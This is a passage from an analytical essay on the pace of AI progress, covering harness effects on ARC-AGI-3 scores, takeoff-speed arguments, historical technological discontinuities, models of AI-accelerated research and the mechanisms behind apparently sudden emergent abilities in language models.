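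OpenAI had complained two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the harness then in use deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

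People who favour scaling can point to results on the same harness. On the standard one, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an earlier OpenAI model just 0.43%. The trained model clearly improved, although OpenAI hasn't said how much of the gain came from size rather than better data or training. Memory alone doesn't account for Astra's top score. Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, on games that are easier than the ones used for official results. OpenAI's context management also isn't specific to games. It restores memory that the model has in normal use, so a supporter of scaling can fairly say that the standard harness was taking that memory away.

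Supporters of modular design can answer that somebody still had to build that memory. At maximum effort, the same network gained about 36 points when engineers changed how its memory was managed. With no reasoning at all, it scored far higher in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point against OpenAI's publicity. It describes what scored 99.9% as "an assembled system" and says that the widely repeated comparison with Sol's 7.8% mixed two different tests.

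Other companies' software seems to have helped a weaker model even more. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes a harness for developers, says the same model reached 99.95% with its product, and TNW reports that Opus 5 completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents measured its own result, and companies testing their own software can normally use only the public games, so its figure may not be comparable with the official score. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% or higher, so researchers can learn little more about the strongest systems from this test.

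The kind of part also matters. Before ARC-AGI-3's release, researchers built harnesses around a few of its public games, then tested them on unseen games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without one. Hanson expected AI to need very many narrow parts like these harnesses. Context management, by contrast, is a single part that helps in many games, and its designers did not need to know anything about them.

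## Whether a simple design makes progress fast

General AI could be slow to arrive even if it does not need dozens of specialised parts, because a simple design can be hard to find and expensive to scale up. Hanson reasoned that the need for many parts would make progress slow. The opposite argument is that a simple design should take few insights, which should mean few delays and fast, perhaps abrupt, progress.

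### Simple designs can take a long time to find

Simple ideas can take decades to find. Almost sixty years passed between Rosenblatt's perceptron and the transformer, although both are built from much the same units. Steven Byrnes (2025) gives other examples in *Foom & Doom 1*. Researchers spent decades confused about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others gave them an elegant framework. Despite a $1 million prize, mathematicians have not proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers whose proof may turn out to be short. A critic who commented on Byrnes's post made a similar point, that a 30-page guide could explain how language models work, yet they took many years of research to develop.

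So a simple design reduces the number of things to invent, but it tells us little about how long each one will take.

### Simple designs can need expensive inputs

Once developers have a design, they still need chips, electricity, data and experiments. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and presents economic models of how AI could speed up its own development. At 4.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, compared with nearly seven if compute only doubled each year.

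The largest training runs probably can't keep growing at the old rate forever. The supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the runs themselves, so the runs have to use a bigger share of the chips each year to keep up their pace. Electricity, investors' money and eventually the size of the economy may also limit growth. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, expects growth to slow appreciably from 2027.

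Better algorithms could partly offset slower growth in compute. By one estimate, they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued while compute only doubled each year, the two together would produce a hundredfold gain in about 2.6 years, compared with 1.8 years at the old rate of compute growth. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so algorithms may also improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

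The experiments themselves use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and models that never became products. Even with a simple design, developers still have to find out which data, settings and training methods work at full size.

One advantage of a simple design is that a company can raise money for chips before it has invented anything new, if it has good reason to think that a larger version of the same network will work better. Revenue also helps pay for chips, and AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. The cost of inputs still limits how fast a simple design can improve, but that limit rises as the product sells.

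### Continuous progress can still be fast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress since Hanson's. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse general AI first. That version would already be extremely useful. By the time anyone had the full version, its weaker predecessors would have transformed the economy, and no group would suddenly hold far more power than everybody else.

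Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. To double in four years, the economy would have to grow about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so his "slow takeoff" is slow only by comparison with a breakthrough that takes days or months. It would also bring large changes earlier, because weaker systems would change the world before the strongest one exists. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

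Christiano does not think the gap between chimpanzees and humans is strong evidence for a jump in AI. Evolution was not selecting for skill with technology, so a large improvement in that skill could go unused for a long time. AI companies are looking for useful abilities and have a strong incentive to use such an improvement as soon as they can.

His argument depends on the slightly worse version being useful. An aeroplane that can fly only nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic is no use for crossing it. If general AI is like that, weaker versions may attract little attention or money until one works.

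### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes expects general AI to arrive in much this way. He believes that language models will never become general AI and that a different learning method, closer to the brain's, will produce it. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he, like Mountcastle, considers more or less uniform. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what people can. Byrnes concludes that at least one very important learning method is still undiscovered.

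Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could use the method to train a human-level system from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He expects that going from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly everything, will take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research over at most two years. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models.

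The gap is small because his imagined system would not learn by imitation. Language models became useful quickly by copying what people had written, but Byrnes thinks this limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. It would look useless for most of its development, and whatever finally got it to human level would soon take it further. Forecasters who followed language models' scores would see no sign of this, because the new method would be improving separately, with few people watching.

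The critic who made the point about the 30-page guide replied that the first versions would be inefficient, so developers would run them on enormous computers and combine them with language models and human data to get results sooner. The critic expected somebody to use a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic also disputed the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs for chess and Go took many years to get from weak human play to the top, and the critic estimated that even AlphaGo Zero's method needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled play to far beyond the best human.

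Byrnes challenged believers in gradual progress to name something that would hold a promising method back for years while still letting it look promising. The critic answered that inefficiency would, because an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and researchers would reduce that step by step. The transformer's gradual gain over the LSTM fits the critic's view better than Byrnes's, but it is only one fairly weak precedent, because those two designs are much more alike than a transformer and a cortex.

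Byrnes says his figures are guesses. His claim that language models get almost all their power from imitation has also become less convincing since 2025, as models trained with reinforcement learning have solved research-level mathematics. But he set a harder test, which requires an AI to write a business plan, found a company and raise its revenue to $1 billion a year with no human help. If language models can do that, his main reason for expecting a new method will be gone. If they stall well short of it, a jump from a different method becomes more plausible, though he estimates only that it might come in 5 to 25 years.

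### How often technologies have jumped

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how unusual such a jump would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for cases in which a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its earlier trend. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). They had no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions and deliberately favoured trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

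AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record had been doubling every ten years and then rose eightfold in five. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 30 years, so the jump put the record 25 years ahead of the trend. It called a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it, and called the jump robust if so.

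Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for about 38 trends. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, including these:

| Event | Measure | Earlier record | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a man-made object | about 1 mile | about 25 miles |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to TNT | about 2 | about 4,500 |
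| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York | about 14 hours | about 24 minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | about 30 kelvin | over 90 kelvin |

Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from their trends, but those trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Grace treats that share as an upper limit for ordinary trends because the researchers were looking for jumps.

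The size of a jump can depend heavily on how the researcher extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships were growing at a steady or exponential rate, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

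Some of the jumps were also predictable. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when two airmen flew across non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not affect the transatlantic record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes, instead of the transatlantic record, could have predicted the jump. If Byrnes is right, forecasters would need to follow small experimental systems in the same way, but they don't know which ones to watch or how well those systems must perform before a jump occurs.

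Grace found that jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. Counting unclear cases, the 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps of at least 10 years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Nuclear weapons brought a huge jump in explosive power per pound but did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. This supports Hanson's view that broad measures of value change more smoothly than narrow ones, and suggests that a jump on one AI benchmark need not mean a jump in general usefulness.

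The study included two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no substantial jump in either. Even AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. But the study's ten-year threshold is very demanding in a field that moves this fast. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a breakthrough worth four years of progress makes them 81 times as efficient. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a substantial jump, though it could matter a great deal.

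### When AI speeds up AI research

Progress might also accelerate without any new learning method if AI systems did more of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's testing, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

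These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would become strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Complete automation of research might not be enough, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Improvements usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a much better research workforce might only keep progress going at the old rate.

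In their model, feedback sustains itself if

r × u × s > 1

- r is the return to research: how much algorithms eventually improve, in percentage terms, for each 1% of extra research effort.
- u is the proportional increase in research productivity when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks.
- s is the number of points that models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

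Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. They set s at 6.5, based on studies of compute and capability. So u has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that u has been around 9% since coding agents came out, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

For example, suppose algorithms become three times as efficient. Models gain about 7 points, and with u at 9% a point, research becomes about 1.9 times as productive. That eventually makes algorithms another 1.9 times as efficient, which leads to shrinking further gains of 1.5 times, 1.2 times, and so on. In this model, the gains still multiply to about 14-fold, compared with 3-fold without feedback. With u at 15%, each tripling would lead to roughly another tripling.

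Both the 9% estimate and the threshold are rough. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year, rather than threefold, when it includes everything developers do. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, and feedback would already be strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If more effort is producing the same progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

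Another way to estimate u gives a lower value. It multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI models by a measure of how well a better model can replace more copies of a worse one. Studies suggest this measure is 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running models for u to reach 15%. They don't publish that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

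All these figures can change as models improve, and they have been rising. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that tests the abilities of AI models, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at roughly 4 times. Both estimates rely on people's own impressions. Two people who co-wrote the paper said in an earlier note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

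An acceleration might also stall. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI finds a way to make one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. If AI then makes the same stage another hundred times cheaper, the total falls only to about $50 million. Progress would surge and then nearly stop until somebody improved the other stage. AI is likely to help more with speeding up programs, which a computer can quickly check, than with designing new architectures, whose benefits may not show in small tests.

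The length of each round matters too. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can't grow without limit in a finite time unless the rounds of improvement shorten rapidly toward zero. Rounds of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on would fit an endless series into two years. If every round needed at least one month for training and testing, at most 24 would fit. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so a minimum round length rules out only the most extreme forms of an intelligence explosion.

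### Adoption

Even if AI abilities grew suddenly, their economic effects might take longer to arrive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that developing models faster doesn't remove such delays, because AI companies also need customers and permission to operate.

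Byrnes thinks this underestimates general AI. Firms now have to adapt AI to each job, whereas a person can learn a new trade without anyone redesigning their brain. A truly general AI could learn jobs the same way, and might soon be able to control an unfamiliar robot after a few hours of practice. That would remove much of the engineering work that slows adoption today, but adoption would still depend on factories, robots, legal approval and customers' trust, at least while people still control them.

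The success of simple designs has undermined one reason to expect slow progress, which was that engineers would have to invent many parts. The costs of compute and experiments remain, and may matter more if growth in the supply of chips and electricity slows. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual economic change but a poor reason to expect gradual change in what AI can do, because a company could have a far more capable model in its laboratory long before economic statistics showed any difference.

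## How steady improvement can produce sudden abilities

Models can gain abilities suddenly without a new learning method and without AI speeding up its own development. As developers enlarge a network without changing its design, its loss falls smoothly, but its score on a particular task can stay near zero through several increases in size and then rise sharply.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

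"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. Techniques can also be emergent, as when asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning before answering helped only at about 10²³ operations.

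The Word in Context test asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the cause was its design, because the network reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a network of similar size that reads in both. Google's later network PaLM, which also reads in one direction, failed the test at 62 billion parameters but passed at 540 billion. A failure that looks like a design fault may therefore only mean that the network is too small.

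The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, but LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better data, including more code and more languages, and from design changes.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

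| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in ten steps | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80%, the model has become much more skilful, but its score on the whole task rises by only 11 points. The smaller improvement from 80% to 95% adds about 49 points.

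Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the loss. If the loss per token falls smoothly as a network grows, the probability of getting a token right, e^(−loss), rises smoothly. The probability of getting all k tokens of an answer right is roughly that probability to the power k, which stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether steady improvement can look sudden, using GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability seemed to arrive suddenly when only fully correct answers got credit, but it improved steadily when the errors in the same answers were counted. Tests with many more questions also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

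Krakauer and colleagues cite scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the models get each digit right independently, those scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Per-digit accuracy rises much more steadily, especially given that the last model is about 13 times the size of the one before it.

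Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady improvement. They argued that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model scores zero if it gives the right answer a probability of 49% and full marks if the probability is 51%. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of LaMDA's results with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, and the jumps disappeared.

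"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that over 92% of claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, involved exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. This figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench results used those scoring rules anyway. The paper's experiments with image networks are stronger evidence. The networks' accuracy improved smoothly with size, but an "emergent" ability appeared when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

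Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of programmers' choice of metric. In the paper, he and his co-authors conclude more cautiously that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and they leave open whether large models have others that are genuinely sudden.

### What the user sees

A small firm might want a model to close its monthly accounts, which takes ten steps. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it gets the accounts right about one month in nine, and somebody has to check everything. At 99%, it gets them right nine months in ten. The firm gains little from knowing that accuracy on each step improved smoothly, because it needs the whole job done. The same is true of an attacker who needs every step of a break-in to work.

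Finer scoring can let forecasters anticipate the jump if accuracy per step follows a predictable curve, but the jump still happens in practice. It is sharper for longer tasks. With 100 steps, the chance of success is 0.6% at 95% accuracy per step, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%.

Steps in real work are rarely independent, and a model may correct its own mistakes. If a model that gets each step right 90% of the time learns to correct half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 95%, and its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. The steps may also require different skills. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites work that found the same effect when an ability combines several skills that each improve smoothly, because their success rates multiply.

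### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Finer scoring doesn't smooth out every curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. All three improved markedly once the loss fell below a certain level.

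Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition accounts for cases where a small, well-trained model can do something that a bigger one can't. It also fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that different architectures with the same loss get similar test results.

Other researchers have found that MMLU scores jump once a model learns the multiple-choice format, so the threshold on the test may have less to do with knowledge than it seems. A model could know a fair amount of law or chemistry before it learns to answer with a letter, but its score would barely reflect that knowledge.

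A loss threshold helps forecasters because they can predict a future model's loss better than most other things about it. But they can locate the threshold only after a model has crossed it. Comparing models from different developers is also difficult because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a model's loss depends partly on its training data.

### Skills learned in separate units

The loss could fall smoothly even if a network learned everything in jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network's knowledge consists of many separate units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method of adding, and the network either has it or doesn't. A network should first learn the quanta that are useful most often, and larger networks should learn more of those useful less often.

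If the k-th most useful skill helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(1+α), a network that has learned the first n skills has a reducible loss roughly proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, so the reducible loss falls as a power law in network size, as in familiar scaling laws.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. Each example contains 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 puzzles. The answer to each puzzle is whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and the network must learn which three matter. Identifying only two doesn't help, because the third can still make the total odd or even. Networks therefore tend to go abruptly from guessing to solving a puzzle.

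The researchers made some puzzles much more common than others. The most common puzzle makes up about 35% of examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800, so learning the hundredth barely changes the average. The sudden gains on all 500 puzzles add up to a smooth curve.

The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for different sizes of Pythia, a family of open models made for research. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one size, as the theory implies for tokens whose prediction depends on a single skill. On most tokens, it improved at several sizes. The researchers think those predictions may draw on several skills, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

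They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them. Many of the groups made sense, including one in which the model was continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, which is within the uncertainty of at least 0.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

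If the theory is right, researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. For example, if learning a skill takes 1,000 useful examples and the skill helps with one token in a billion, the network needs about a trillion tokens. But it would be hard to know what to count for a skill that no model has yet shown.

### Induction heads

Researchers have watched one ability form inside real networks, in enough detail to say how it works. An induction head is an attention head that spots a repeated pattern and continues it. Suppose a text begins "Vell Tarn was late, so the others started without Vell". The name is invented, so the network can't have learned it in training, but two heads working together can predict "Tarn":

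1. In an early layer, one head looks from each token to the token just before it and copies information about it. The list of numbers for "Tarn" now also records that "Vell" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Vell". The query amounts to a search for a token that came right after an earlier "Vell", and the key for "Tarn" matches it.
3. The induction head puts most of its weight on "Tarn", copies its value and so raises the probability that "Tarn" comes next.

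The method works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence. It needs at least two layers because the induction head uses information that the earlier head has moved.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from what it has read so far. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of this gain appeared during a short period early in training, when the induction heads formed. The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

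When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later. In small models, deleting the induction heads removed much of the models' ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, so induction heads may account for only part of what those models do.

The change is probably sudden because neither head is much use for this purpose without the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a smaller experiment that fits this explanation. A network had to pick the correct label from two in its prompt. It first learned to choose between them at random. Then, as induction circuits formed, its loss suddenly dropped to nearly zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%.

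A single change of this kind could affect results on many tests. Krakauer and colleagues mention research that attributes many so-called emergent abilities to a general improvement in learning from examples in the prompt, together with training to follow instructions. If that is right, some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues listed separately may have a common cause.

### Grokking

The small network that learned to add on a clock face showed another kind of delay, called grokking, in which the test score jumps when the training loss is already close to zero. A developer who watched only the training loss would miss the change.

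Grokking happens when a network trains on the same limited data many times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, which makes memorising all of it much harder. This kind of delay may therefore be less common in them.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a delay that doesn't depend on memorising. The networks went through their data only once and at first did badly on both training and test examples. Meanwhile, they gradually built internal features that had little visible effect on their performance, and then they suddenly mastered the whole task. Using the data only once is closer to how developers train language models, though the tasks were artificial.

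### Runs that differ only by chance

Two networks with the same design and training data can turn out differently. Each run starts from random parameters and takes its examples in a random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a jump in ability came from size or the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, with 200 random seeds at each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

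Single training runs can be misleading. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing network sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. That would look like a sharp threshold even though the odds improved steadily, and another researcher might find the threshold at a different size.

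Single runs can also hide a change that really is sudden. In the addition experiment, highly successful runs first appeared with three-layer networks, but most runs didn't succeed until the networks were considerably larger. A researcher who ran only one three-layer network would probably have seen it fail and concluded that the task needed a bigger one.

To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues instead measured the loss on the worst digit of each answer, and the groups remained. They also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "The dog that can swim does bark". Most six-layer networks applied the English rule every time,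 but some never did.

Because training large language models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, the team took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it again with 80 different random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. When that share was raised to 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With the same 10% mixture, every run of a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25% or higher.

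The Qwen runs differed mostly in whether the model had learned to answer with a letter, which is a modest ability. The result is still useful to developers because the loss on training text didn't split into two groups, so they couldn't have used it to tell which kind of model they had.

### Sparse attention patterns

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this variation in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and copies saved throughout training. The tasks included repeating a sequence and completing sentences such as "When Priya and Tom left the café, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Priya".

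The models learned each task at unpredictable times. Larger models learned earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned to repeat the sequence. The probability of the correct answer stayed low and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies. Later in training, the copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a jump between two of them took less than 1% of the run.

To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy just before it. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines which earlier tokens a head draws on. With these patterns, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could. It already had most of the components it needed, but its heads had been drawing on the wrong tokens.

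The patterns are hard to learn because they are sparse, meaning only a few of the available tokens matter. In a separate experiment, Baherwani and colleagues gave small transformers puzzles similar to Michaud and colleagues', in which each answer depends on whether certain bits add up to an odd or even number. With 8 bits to search, the networks could learn any pattern. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps unless the answer depended on a single bit or on all of them. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right bits in a 16-bit version, the networks learned it almost immediately.

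Adding more attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a larger model makes more attempts at once. If so, the chance of finding a pattern could rise steadily with size while each model still acquires the ability suddenly.

Architecture mattered in these experiments too. MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with a fixed way of combining positions, learned the odd-or-even puzzles about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on a task that required working out a rule from earlier text. Mamba, the state-space model, did worse than the transformer on both. So even if different designs have similar abilities at the same loss, they may acquire a particular ability at different times. The evidence comes from elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, so abilities such as planning a long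 project may develop differently.

### The word "emergence"

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling any of this emergence merely because it is sudden or surprising. Their own standard is a new and simpler description of the whole system, which doesn't require an abrupt change. McKenzie (2025) reviews the concept across the sciences in *Emergence* and takes novelty as its defining feature. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, although a single gold atom is not. McKenzie adds that nobody has shown that emergence must be discontinuous or unpredictable.

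By this standard, the jump in the ten-step task is not emergence, because nothing inside the model needs to have reorganised. The network that learned modular addition did reorganise, but gradually. Induction heads come closest to satisfying both uses of the word, since they form abruptly and follow a short rule that works on any tokens. Krakauer and colleagues have a good case about terminology, and "sudden" or "unpredicted" would often be clearer than "emergent". But their definition doesn't help a developer predict whether the next model will have abilities nobody expected.

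For that purpose, what matters is the trace that each mechanism leaves before an ability appears:

| Mechanism | What may change gradually | Advance warning it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Accuracy on each step | Fewer mistakes per attempt while the whole-task score is still near zero |
| Loss threshold | The loss | A forecast of when the loss will reach the threshold, once some model has crossed it |
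| Skills learned in separate units | The number of skills learned | An estimate of how often the skill would help with the training text |
| Induction heads | Perhaps very little | Little beforehand, though a bump in the loss and new attention patterns show the change as it happens |
| Grokking | The general method inside the network | Internal measurements, if researchers already know what method to look for |
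| Chance differences between runs | The share of runs that succeed | Occasional successes when developers train many small models |
| Sparse attention patterns | How early and how reliably models find the pattern | Late or occasional success in smaller models |

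## Predicting an ability from smaller models

Before training a large model, a developer can predict its loss fairly well by training several small models and extrapolating from their results. It is much harder to predict whether the large model will write working programs or answer legal questions correctly, and researchers usually try to do this in two steps.

### From compute to loss to score

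The first step is to fit a formula such as Chinchilla's to the small models and use it to predict the large model's loss. The second is to compare the small models' losses with their scores on a task, fit another curve, and find the score at the predicted loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form for the second curve:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

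Here x is a model's loss on a fixed collection of text, y is its result on the task, and a, b and c are constants that the forecaster fits to the small models. If the formula is right, plotting y against e^(cx) gives a straight line, which is easy to extend.

The loss is a useful middle step because models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, whatever their size. A developer can therefore also use copies saved partway through training, which cover a wide range of losses and take little extra compute.

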